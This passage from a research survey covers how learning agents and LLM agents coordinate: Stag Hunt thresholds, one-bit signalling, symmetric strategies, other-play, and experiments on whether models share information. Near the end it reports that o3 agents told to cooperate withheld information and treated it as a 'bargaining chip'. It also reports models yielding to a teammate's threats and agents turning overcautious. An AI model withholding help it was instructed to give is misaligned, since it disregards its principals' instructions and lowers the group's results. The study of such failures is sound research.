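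The agents must estimate the payoffs, which they don't know at first. Because the estimates are noisy, two equally good joint choices will almost never look exactly equal. Each agent therefore counts a joint choice as optimal if its estimated payoff is within some margin of the best, and shrinks that margin more slowly than the agent's estimates improve. The method requires every agent to see what all the others did, which is reasonable for a few agents with a shared log but harder for a large group.

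This theoretical solution did not make the climbing game easy for commonly used methods. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes.

Optimism is also a bad rule for agents whose payoffs differ. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) discusses an older algorithm, Friend-Q, in which each agent assumes the others will help it get its best result. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best when it defects and the other cooperates, so both agents defect.

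Kant-Q, the algorithm Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, keeps the optimism but considers only joint choices in which every agent does the same thing. After each round, an agent learns its own reward and one extra bit, which is 1 if all the agents chose the same action. It updates its estimates only when the bit is 1, so rounds in which a partner explores a different action never affect them. In the climbing game, such agents would record only the rewards 11, 7 and 5, and would choose X. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in any symmetric Markov game the agents' estimates converge to the same values, which identify the best policy for all of them to share.

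Agents in a large group rarely choose the same action by chance, so they also need a common random seed that makes them all explore the same action at once. With this seed, Kant-Q sustained a simulated fishery shared by up to 200 agents, but it can't learn a plan that gives agents different roles.

### Caring about the partner's reward

Changing what the agents maximise can also help. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents that maximise (1 − α) times their own reward plus α times their partner's. These agents are selfish at α = 0, welfare-maximising at α = 1/2 and altruistic at α = 1.

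Let h be the payoff when both agents contribute, g the payoff for contributing alone, c the payoff for working alone while the partner contributes, and m the payoff when both work alone. An agent should contribute if it thinks the probability that its partner will do so is above

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

In the earlier Stag Hunt, h = 9, g = 0, c = 8 and m = 7. As before, the formula gives 7/8 for a selfish agent and 3/8 for a welfare-maximising one. It reaches zero at α = 7/8.

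A learning agent contributes if its confidence that the other will contribute starts above this threshold, and works alone if it starts below. When both start above, each becomes more confident as it sees the other contribute, whereas two agents that start below see each other work alone and become less confident. Lowering the threshold therefore means that more starting points lead to the good equilibrium.

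One prosocial agent can be enough for both agents to reach the good stable outcome. Suppose both start out 80% confident that the other will contribute, and after each round they move a tenth of the way towards what they just saw. Two selfish agents would keep working alone, since each contributes only if its confidence is above 7/8. If Ada's agent maximises welfare instead, it contributes from the start. After five rounds, Ben's selfish agent is 88% confident and starts to contribute, while Ada's agent is still confident enough, at 47%, to keep contributing. From then on, each user gets 9 per round instead of 7. Ada gets nothing in the first five rounds, but after 18 more her total is higher than if both agents had been selfish. If both agents had started at 60%, Ada's would have stopped contributing before Ben's started.

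Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained policy-gradient agents on a Stag Hunt that pays each agent 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the loss from hunting alone. With these payoffs, the selfish threshold approaches 1 as the loss grows, while the welfare-maximising threshold stays below 1/2. Selfish pairs did poorly when the loss was large. Pairs with one welfare-maximising agent did almost as well as pairs with two.

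The result was weaker in larger groups. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

In a "weak-link" game, five agents each chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determined the project's success. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. If the other four choose at random, raising one's own effort from 4 to 5 helps only when all four have chosen 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. The extra effort is wasted in every other round, so an agent that cares about the group has little reason to make it.

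Prosocial pairs also did better in several simulated worlds with moving agents, including a version of the video game Pong. In one world, a stag chased the nearest agent, and having only one prosocial agent helped little. The chased agent usually met the stag alone while exploring, and learned to avoid it.

These experiments date from 2017, and later research concentrated on social dilemmas, where a partner can exploit a prosocial learner. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains agents that give part of their reward to others but adjust how much they give according to the relationship they have learned to expect. Xu and colleagues question total welfare as a goal because it can favour very unequal outcomes. Their agents instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which is higher for payoffs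 of 15 and 15 than for 25 and 5, although both pairs total 30.

### Finding the best total without knowing others' payoffs

Prosocial learners need to know their partners' rewards. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if an agent can follow it without that knowledge. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell that uncoupled learning can't guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. In 2014, Marden, Young and Pao published an uncoupled rule that targets the highest total payoff instead.

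Each agent remembers an action, the payoff it brought and a private "mood", either content or discontent. Payoffs run from 0 to 1.

- A content agent nearly always repeats its action, and stays content as long as its payoff doesn't change.
- If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent.
- A discontent agent acts at random. After receiving a payoff u, it becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is a small number.

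Agents are therefore much more likely to settle for high payoffs than for low ones. If n discontent agents try a joint choice with total payoff W, the probability that all of them become content is ε^(n − W), the product of their separate probabilities. As ε approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at the joint choice with the highest total, although they never compute that total. In Ada and Ben's game, the agents would cooperate, even though each responds only to its own payoff and mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

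The rule requires the game to be *interdependent*, meaning that every group of agents can affect the payoff of somebody outside it. Otherwise, one group could be discontent without disturbing the rest. The rule is also slow. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds only as exploration fades to zero, and that less exploration means slower learning.

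Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin speed this up by letting agents broadcast something like their mood. Each agent tries strategies at random and estimates whether its current one is within some tolerance of its best response. If not, it sends 0. If so, it sends 1 with probability ξ^(C − U), where U is its own payoff, C is at least the highest possible payoff and ξ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, for a game with a single state, each agent counts how often it was using each action when everyone sent 1. After enough trials, it commits to the action with the highest count.

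Suppose the agents in the climbing game have zero tolerance, with C = 11 and ξ = 0.9. Both can send 1 only at the two equilibria. When both choose X, they always send 1. When both choose Y, each sends 1 with probability 0.9⁴, so both send 1 43% of the time. X therefore produces more than twice as many unanimous signals, and the agents commit to it.

The tolerance sets how far the agents may depart from equilibrium. In Ada and Ben's original game, defecting always earns an agent 5 more than cooperating, so only mutual defection can get unanimous signals if the tolerance is below 5, while every outcome can at a tolerance of 5. With C = 25 and ξ = 0.9, the agents unanimously endorse mutual cooperation 35% of the time they try it, compared with 12% for one-sided defection and 4% for mutual defection, so they commit to cooperating.

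Kiremitci and colleagues compare a learning group with one that always plays the best outcome the tolerances allow. They prove that the learning group's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with time, apart from some approximation error, so its average shortfall per round becomes very small.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the signals. Every agent must reliably receive every other agent's bit and send its own bits according to the rule. Agents use the signals to report how satisfied they are, which is not bargaining, but an agent could try to steer the group by sending 0 at every outcome except its favourite. The agents also have to sample joint choices at random, and sixteen agents with two actions each would try any particular joint choice only once in 65,536 trials on average.

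Kiremitci and Sayin relax the first assumption for games with a single state. Their agents communicate only with neighbours, over links that change and sometimes fail. Each agent passes on a dated table of everyone's recent signals, and compares several versions of it to work out whether all the agents were content at a given time.

### Learning to reach a Berge equilibrium

Two agents can learn to reach a Berge equilibrium through any existing method that finds Nash equilibria, if the developer gives each agent its partner's reward. This works because the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of its dual, the same game with the players' rewards swapped.

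Leonardos and colleagues' guarantee also applies to the dual game. In a two-player game with an exact potential P, Ada's payoff is P plus a term u that depends only on what Ben's agent does, and Ben's payoff is P plus a term v that depends only on what Ada's agent does. After the swap, Ada's agent maximises P + v and Ben's agent maximises P + u. P + u + v is a potential for the dual game because neither agent can change the term missing from its own objective. In Ada and Ben's original game, this potential is 40 when both agents cooperate, 25 when only one defects and 10 when both defect, so the learners reach mutual cooperation.

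Swapping rewards also helps in the Stag Hunt, where contributing gives the partner more no matter how much the partner explores. It changes nothing in the climbing game, where both agents already get the same reward. In the concert game, it would teach both people to stay at home.

With three or more agents, a Berge equilibrium has to withstand joint changes, which independent learners don't test. In the earlier example, a joint job pays 9 if at least two of three agents choose the fast server, 0 if only one does and 7 if none does, so two agents have to switch together to gain from leaving the slow server. If each agent usually chooses the slow server but tries the fast one in 5% of rounds, Ada's agent earns about 0.9 on average from the fast server and 6.3 from the slow one, so it stays with the slow one. Two particular agents try the fast server together once in 400 rounds on average,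 but each averages that success with the many rounds in which it tried the fast server alone and earned nothing. The agents would leave the slow server only if they tried the fast one more than 28% of the time.

In larger groups, altruistic agents that each receive the sum of the others' rewards can still settle at outcomes that are not Berge equilibria.

There appear to be no published results on agents that learn to reach Berge equilibria in groups of three or more. The nearest work, *Characterization and Detection of epsilon-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria* (Gaskó, Suciu and colleagues, 2014), computes approximate equilibria with an evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of 150 joint choices over 150 generations. To compare two joint choices, the program counts how many players would gain if all the others switched from the first to the second, and how many would gain from the reverse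 switch. The program is centralized and has access to every player's payoffs, so it does not model agents learning.

One of their examples also shows that finding a Berge equilibrium is not always useful. Each player has 10 units and can contribute any amount to a common pot, and every player receives 0.4 times the total. At the Berge equilibrium, everyone contributes everything. Each player ends up with 12 units if there are three players, but only 8 if there are two, which is less than the 10 each would have kept if nobody had contributed.

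A simple learning rule for small games could combine one-bit signals with Corley and Kwain's measure of disappointment. The agents would first try every joint choice, and each would record the highest payoff it received from each of its own actions. They would then choose at random, and each would send 1 whenever its payoff equalled the record for the action it was using. When all of them sent 1, nobody would be disappointed, so they would be at a Berge equilibrium and could stay there. This requires payoffs without noise, honest signals and enough time to try everything. The agents would also stop at the first Berge equilibrium they found, even a bad one. In the gift game, which has no Berge equilibrium, they would search forever.

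## Can identical agents divide a task without talking?

Copies of one model that read the same prompt all use the same decision rule, which may involve randomness. This is called a *symmetric strategy*. It helps in Hi-Lo, where both agents should choose the fast server, but it causes problems when the agents need to do different things, because they will all do the same thing unless the rule randomises.

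### The best rule that every agent can share

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with two self-driving taxis in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. Either way of splitting up is optimal, but the taxis run the same program in the same situation, so they cannot settle which goes where. If each independently serves the work group with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5.

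Both taxis tossing a fair coin is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every common-payoff game, if no small change to the shared rule would raise the payoff, then no agent can raise it by switching alone, even to a very different action.

To see why, suppose one agent could raise the expected payoff by g if it alone switched to some action. Now suppose all n agents switch to that action with a small probability ε. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about nε, so these cases add about nεg to the expected payoff. The chance that two or more switch is of order ε², so any harm from those cases is smaller than the gain when ε is small enough. The small shared change would therefore raise the expected payoff, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

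In the taxi game, the payoff at p = 0.3 is 1.42. One taxi could raise it to 1.7 by always going to work, so p = 0.3 is not an equilibrium. It is not a local optimum either, since the payoff rises to about 1.43 if both taxis move to p = 0.31.

The theorem matters for training because developers often train a single set of parameters for all the agents in a team. Once that training reaches a local optimum, improving the result requires changing at least two copies. The theorem also covers agents that will have different places or roles, as long as each agent is equally likely to get any of them when the developer chooses the rule.

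Randomising is not always worthwhile. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. They get nothing for any other combination. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time. Successfully dividing the roles would have to be worth about 2.6 to justify the attempt, so identical robots do better by all choosing a.

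A randomised optimum can also be fragile. If one taxi starts going to work 51% of the time, the other does strictly better by always going home. The payoff rises above 1.5 if the taxis change their probabilities in opposite directions and falls below it if they change them in the same direction. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared rule that randomises does not withstand small joint changes that differ between agents. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best shared rule they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. If owners each adjust their own copy, even for the good of the team, such a group could therefore end up behaving very differently from how its developer set it up.

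### Nine jobs and two servers

The last round of Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment poses the same problem as the taxi game. Nine jobs are left, and one server has room for six while the other has room for two. Identical agents that don't randomise all choose the same server, so they complete six jobs on the larger one or two on the smaller one, although eight is possible.

Suppose each agent independently chooses the larger server with probability p. The expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40 when p is about 0.74 and is almost the same at 0.75. Even then, the group completes all eight jobs only 54% of the time, because the number of agents on each server varies.

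By Emmons and colleagues' theorem, p = 0.74 would be an equilibrium if the agents maximised the number of jobs the group completes, but it is not one for agents that care only about their own jobs. At that value, each would succeed 86% of the time on the larger server and 71% on the smaller one, so each would choose the larger one more often. Their symmetric equilibrium is at p = 0.81, where the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. Selfishness would therefore reduce the group's average by about a tenth of a job, while failing to randomise reduces it by 1.4.

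The researchers' code made the choices in the first three rounds so that every group started the last round from the same point. In the first two rounds, it sent every unfinished agent to the smaller server. In the third, it sent one agent to the larger server, which had just recovered, and the rest to the smaller one. Seven of the sixteen jobs were then complete. The nine remaining agents all read the out-of-date status report and a record showing that the larger server had just processed a job. Each agent then chose a server without seeing the others' choices.

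The researchers told each agent to finish its own job, so the experiment tests whether identical agents can split up when doing so is in each one's interest, not whether they have goodwill.

Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups with each of five models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the larger server in all 216 decisions, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 215. Claude Opus 5.5 chose it 212 times and refused to answer four times. Groups of these four models completed about six jobs each. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers, but it sent 147 of its 216 requests to the smaller one and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

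In a separate test, Haiku's agents still all chose the larger server when told that nine of them were competing. Agents with identical prompts can make different choices only if the model's output is random, and Haiku's choice had no randomness. In an earlier run with a more compact status report, Luna chose the larger server 74% of the time and completed 7.33 jobs, close to the best that identical independent agents can expect. With a more detailed layout of the same report, it chose that server 98% of the time and completed 6.17 jobs.

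Haiku's agents still all chose the larger server when only six jobs remained or when they had a second round to try again, but in these cases they lost nothing by crowding onto it.

### Giving the agents different numbers

The simplest remedy is to make the prompts differ. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

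| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The entries are the average number of jobs completed in the last round. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to the larger server in both number conditions (160 and 158 of 216). But nine of its 24 groups completed all eight jobs with different numbers, compared with none with a shared number.

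Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In a related test, it never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. When the group shared a number, all its members tended to fall on the same side of the threshold.

Haiku did not use the number until the researchers supplied a rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server and all the others to the larger one. Haiku and Sol both followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. This average is slightly above 7.40 only because of the particular numbers drawn. When random numbers are drawn independently, the number of agents below any threshold varies from group to group, so some capacity goes unused.

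Labels would work better than random numbers. If an operator numbered the agents from 1 to 9 and told agents 8 and 9 to use the smaller server, the group would complete eight jobs every time. But the operator would need to know the number of agents and the capacity of each server.

#### The same failure with a shared goal

Agents with a common payoff can fail in the same way. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and told them to minimise a shared loss. Each agent chose whether to participate, and the target was one third of the group. The loss is (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participates. It is 0.007 if exactly one agent participates, 0.111 if nobody does, and 0.056 on average if each agent participates independently with probability 1/3.

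Each prompt could include an identifier, a long string of random digits. Without being told to, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own identifier or random number, this worked about as well as independent random choices, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, and losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, higher than if no agent had participated.

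Asking the agents to randomize helped only partly. The researchers instructed each agent to participate at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. When the agents shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

Even distinct identifiers fail to separate agents if they match in the part that the model uses. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits and fall in nearly the same part of the range. With these identifiers, participation rose to 95% for Sol and 93% for Gemini, and the loss was higher than with a single shared identifier.

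### The road that agents avoid

Identical agents can find it harder to split up when they think about what the others will do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road used by a fraction x of the agents takes 20 + 80x minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. If each agent tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning. They knew their own recent travel times and had instructions to consider how others might react to the same information.

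| Daily message | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Both roads' travel times yesterday | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road. They often explained that others would switch to the emptier road and crowd it, and because nearly all reasoned this way, few switched. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by switching alone. The outcome was far from a Nash equilibrium, yet it lasted for all 100 days of an extended run.

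These results vary by model. The warning also lengthened travel times for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither model settled on one road. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's average travel time under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded onto one road even with only the tip.

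Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of twenty that otherwise received yesterday's travel times, the typical journey took 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents did and 95 when all twenty did. The warned minority avoided the emptier road, which offset the others' rush towards it.

People did not need this help. Twelve groups of twenty people averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently followed the information and others consistently did the opposite. Their habits varied about three times as much as they would have if everyone had chosen at random with the same probabilities. This variety probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

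When people and agents shared the roads, the agents kept avoiding the emptier road and people learned to take it. In groups of fifteen agents and five people, the people chose that road 91% of the time and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If these had been real journeys, people who delegated the choice to an agent would have had longer trips because their agent chose like the other agents.

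The format of a message can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading one another's relative positions. GPT agents lined up when they read numerical summaries of those positions but not when they read histograms. In one setting, Claude agents did the reverse.

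### Conventions that strangers do not share

Copies of one program can also divide a task by convention, such as letting the agent on the left go first, but an agent from another developer may follow the opposite convention. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that work well from the first meeting with partners they have never trained with. The agents' developers are allowed to agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what the agents will do in a particular game.

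Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a ten-lever game. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Agents trained together through self-play learn to pull one of the nine. Which one they learn depends on chance, so two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that agents who haven't trained together can tell apart from the rest.

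*Other-play* leads agents to that choice by changing what they maximise in training. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. An agent can't rely on a particular one of the nine levers if its partner's labels for them keep changing, but the lever that pays 0.9 keeps its identity under every relabelling.

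Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The colours of the cards are interchangeable. Agents trained by self-play scored 24.0 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.5 with partners from separate runs. Other-play raised the score with partners from separate runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.8 points with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a leading self-play agent.

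Other-play removes arbitrary conventions, but it doesn't always leave a single best strategy. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents each choose one of two identical servers on two consecutive nights, and succeed on any night when they match. If they match by luck on the first night, they can match again on the second by both staying or both switching. The two rules are equally good, and neither depends on what the servers are called, so other-play may teach one agent to stay and the other to switch. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can fail because of ties like this. A shared tie-breaking rule would solve this, but they point out that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid agreeing on arbitrary choices in advance.

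Other-play also doesn't help agents take different roles when nothing distinguishes the roles. In the taxi game, every strategy scores 1.5 under the other-play objective, because relabelling the partner's destinations makes the partner equally likely to go to either. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which agents have to pick the same card out of five interchangeable ones. Each agent can see where its partner is directing its attention, which lets separately trained agents converge on a card during play. The agents exchange no words, but they must be able to observe each other before they choose.

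Other-play also requires the developer to know which labels are interchangeable. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by rewarding agents during training for keeping their choices random. They prove that with a large enough reward for randomness, an idealised policy-gradient method always reaches the same strategy, and that this strategy treats interchangeable actions alike. The approach set a new record in Hanabi for play between separately trained agents. But in some other games, a reward large enough to make every training run reach the same strategy led to very poor play.

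Most of this evidence comes from agents that share code and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) also varied the code in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using eleven implementations of other-play. In Yokai, another cooperative test environment, agents averaged 4.85 with partners from a different implementation and 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same implementation. This is encouraging for developers who agree on a method, although the test covers only one environment.

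#### Language models and natural-sounding conventions

Language models learn conventions from their training text. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, who tries to guess which it is. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove the wall, which subtracts 5 points but lets Bob guess correctly, leaving 5. She can also turn on a light for free, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. Alice can instead end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Removing the wall is the best choice with a stranger.

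Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned it on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did remove the wall. More capable models were not reliably better, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that it was playing with an identical instance of itself, even though copies could have relied on any convention that the model followed consistently. It removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It then turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so its partner could not use the light to work out which animal it had seen.

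The researchers also wrote a short set of principles that independent developers could all put in their agents' prompts. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. With the principles in their prompts, agents consistently removed the wall, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine games and GPT-5.2 in five of nine. But in games that gave them time to establish a convention, the agents became too cautious and kept taking the safe option instead of establishing one.

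Some tasks offer no safe way to avoid dividing the roles. In one of the nine games, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to change places, but only one fits through the middle at a time. If both try to enter or both wait, neither moves. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to give way to the other. If each agent at the narrow point drives forward with probability 1/2 each turn, exactly one enters half the time, so it takes two turns on average for one to get in.

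## Do language-model agents told to cooperate actually do so?

Whether language-model agents help each other when told to cooperate depends heavily on the model, even when helping takes no coordination. For example, if Ada's agent needs a figure that Ben's agent has, Ben's agent only has to send it. Other kinds of help do take coordination. Two agents that meet in a tunnel can block each other even if both want to help, because they have to take different roles.

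### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made helping as easy as they could. Ten copies of one model work in a simulated company for twenty rounds. Each agent starts with different pieces of information, out of 100 in total. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Submitting a task earns the agent $10,000. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

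An agent that follows these instructions should answer every request. But each task's revenue goes to the agent that submits it, so an agent earns nothing by sending information. The researchers call this the *instruction–utility gap*. Selfish agents would be indifferent about sharing, so everyone sharing and nobody sharing would both be stable. In Ada and Ben's original game, an agent cooperated only if it gave the other user more than a third of the weight it gave its own. Here any positive weight is enough, because sharing doesn't reduce the sender's revenue.

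If all the agents request what they lack, answer every request and submit promptly, each completes two tasks every two rounds, and the group completes 200 in total. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 because information gradually spreads among the agents. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with that ceiling, running each model five times.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. Software sent either all the requests, leaving the agents only to reply and submit, or all the replies, leaving them only to ask and submit. In another set of runs, agents earned a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

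| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer had to answer requests, so it understood how to ask for information and submit tasks, and its problem was replying. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, usually replied when software sent the requests, but it was bad at asking for what it needed.

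Even moderate withholding can seriously hinder a task that needs several pieces of information. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. At that rate, an agent that needs four pieces, each from a different agent, would get all of them on the first attempt only 13% of the time.

Yadav and colleagues also searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting. About 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. None of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although nobody had suggested trading. The o3 agents introduced bargaining into a game that didn't need it, and the group earned less as a result.

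The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, which should have made its work easier. It answered a smaller share of requests and submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information to complete, down from 95%. Its notes contained almost no language about withholding. The number of automatic requests may have confused it, so a low score in this test doesn't always mean that a model is unwilling to help.

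The sharing bonus nearly tripled o3's output. This fits the idea that o3 was indifferent to helping, but indifference can't be the whole explanation. With a bonus, both a selfish agent and a welfare-maximising one should share everything, but the o3 agents answered only 69% of requests and reached about half the ceiling, so neither disposition describes them well.

Spelling out the policy also helped. When the researchers told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit as soon as they could, GPT-5-mini rose from 39% to 77% of the ceiling and o3 from 17% to 31%. Yadav and colleagues see the policy mainly as a remedy for incompetence. But it also tells agents to share, and GPT-5-mini gained more from it than from the bonus, even though its main problem seemed to be answering requests. Some agents may not have taken "cooperate" to mean "answer every request".

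Developers can also reward sharing during training. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), each agent sees part of a table of ratings and earns rewards for providing or requesting information that helps the team find the right answer. After training, the agents shared more of their private information and made better use of what teammates told them.

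### Do newer models help more?

Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model joins a small team in which a scripted teammate creates a problem. The researchers score a model only on tasks it can solve alone when it has all the facts, so that a failure reflects poor teamwork and not a lack of ability.

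In some of these tasks, a teammate knows the decisive fact but doesn't realise it matters, so the model has to ask for it. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 30%.

Other tasks test whether a model helps without being asked. In one, the model buys supplies for a university. A supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, and an absent colleague has an approved order of £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In a hospital task, however, Opus noticed a colleague's scheduling error that Astra missed.

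On tasks like these, the flagship models passed 73% of tests and the open-weight models 16%. The failures seem to come more from inattention than from unwillingness. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but 72% on busy ones. The counts of whether a model noticed depend on what it wrote in its messages, so they may miss cases where it noticed a problem and said nothing.

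Groups of newer models can also fail to combine what they know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

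*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares eleven models working alone and in groups. The weakest models lost about half their solo success when they had to coordinate, and stronger models lost less. Ability therefore matters in some kinds of teamwork, even though it did not predict performance among Yadav and colleagues' eight models. Both results can be true because a model can be good at coordinating and still withhold information.

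Models can also reduce total welfare by being too accommodating. In Wu and colleagues' negotiation tasks, the flagship models found the split with the highest total value 84% of the time with an ordinary teammate, but only 14% of the time when the teammate pressed for a worse one and threatened to leave. The loss was small, as the deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average.

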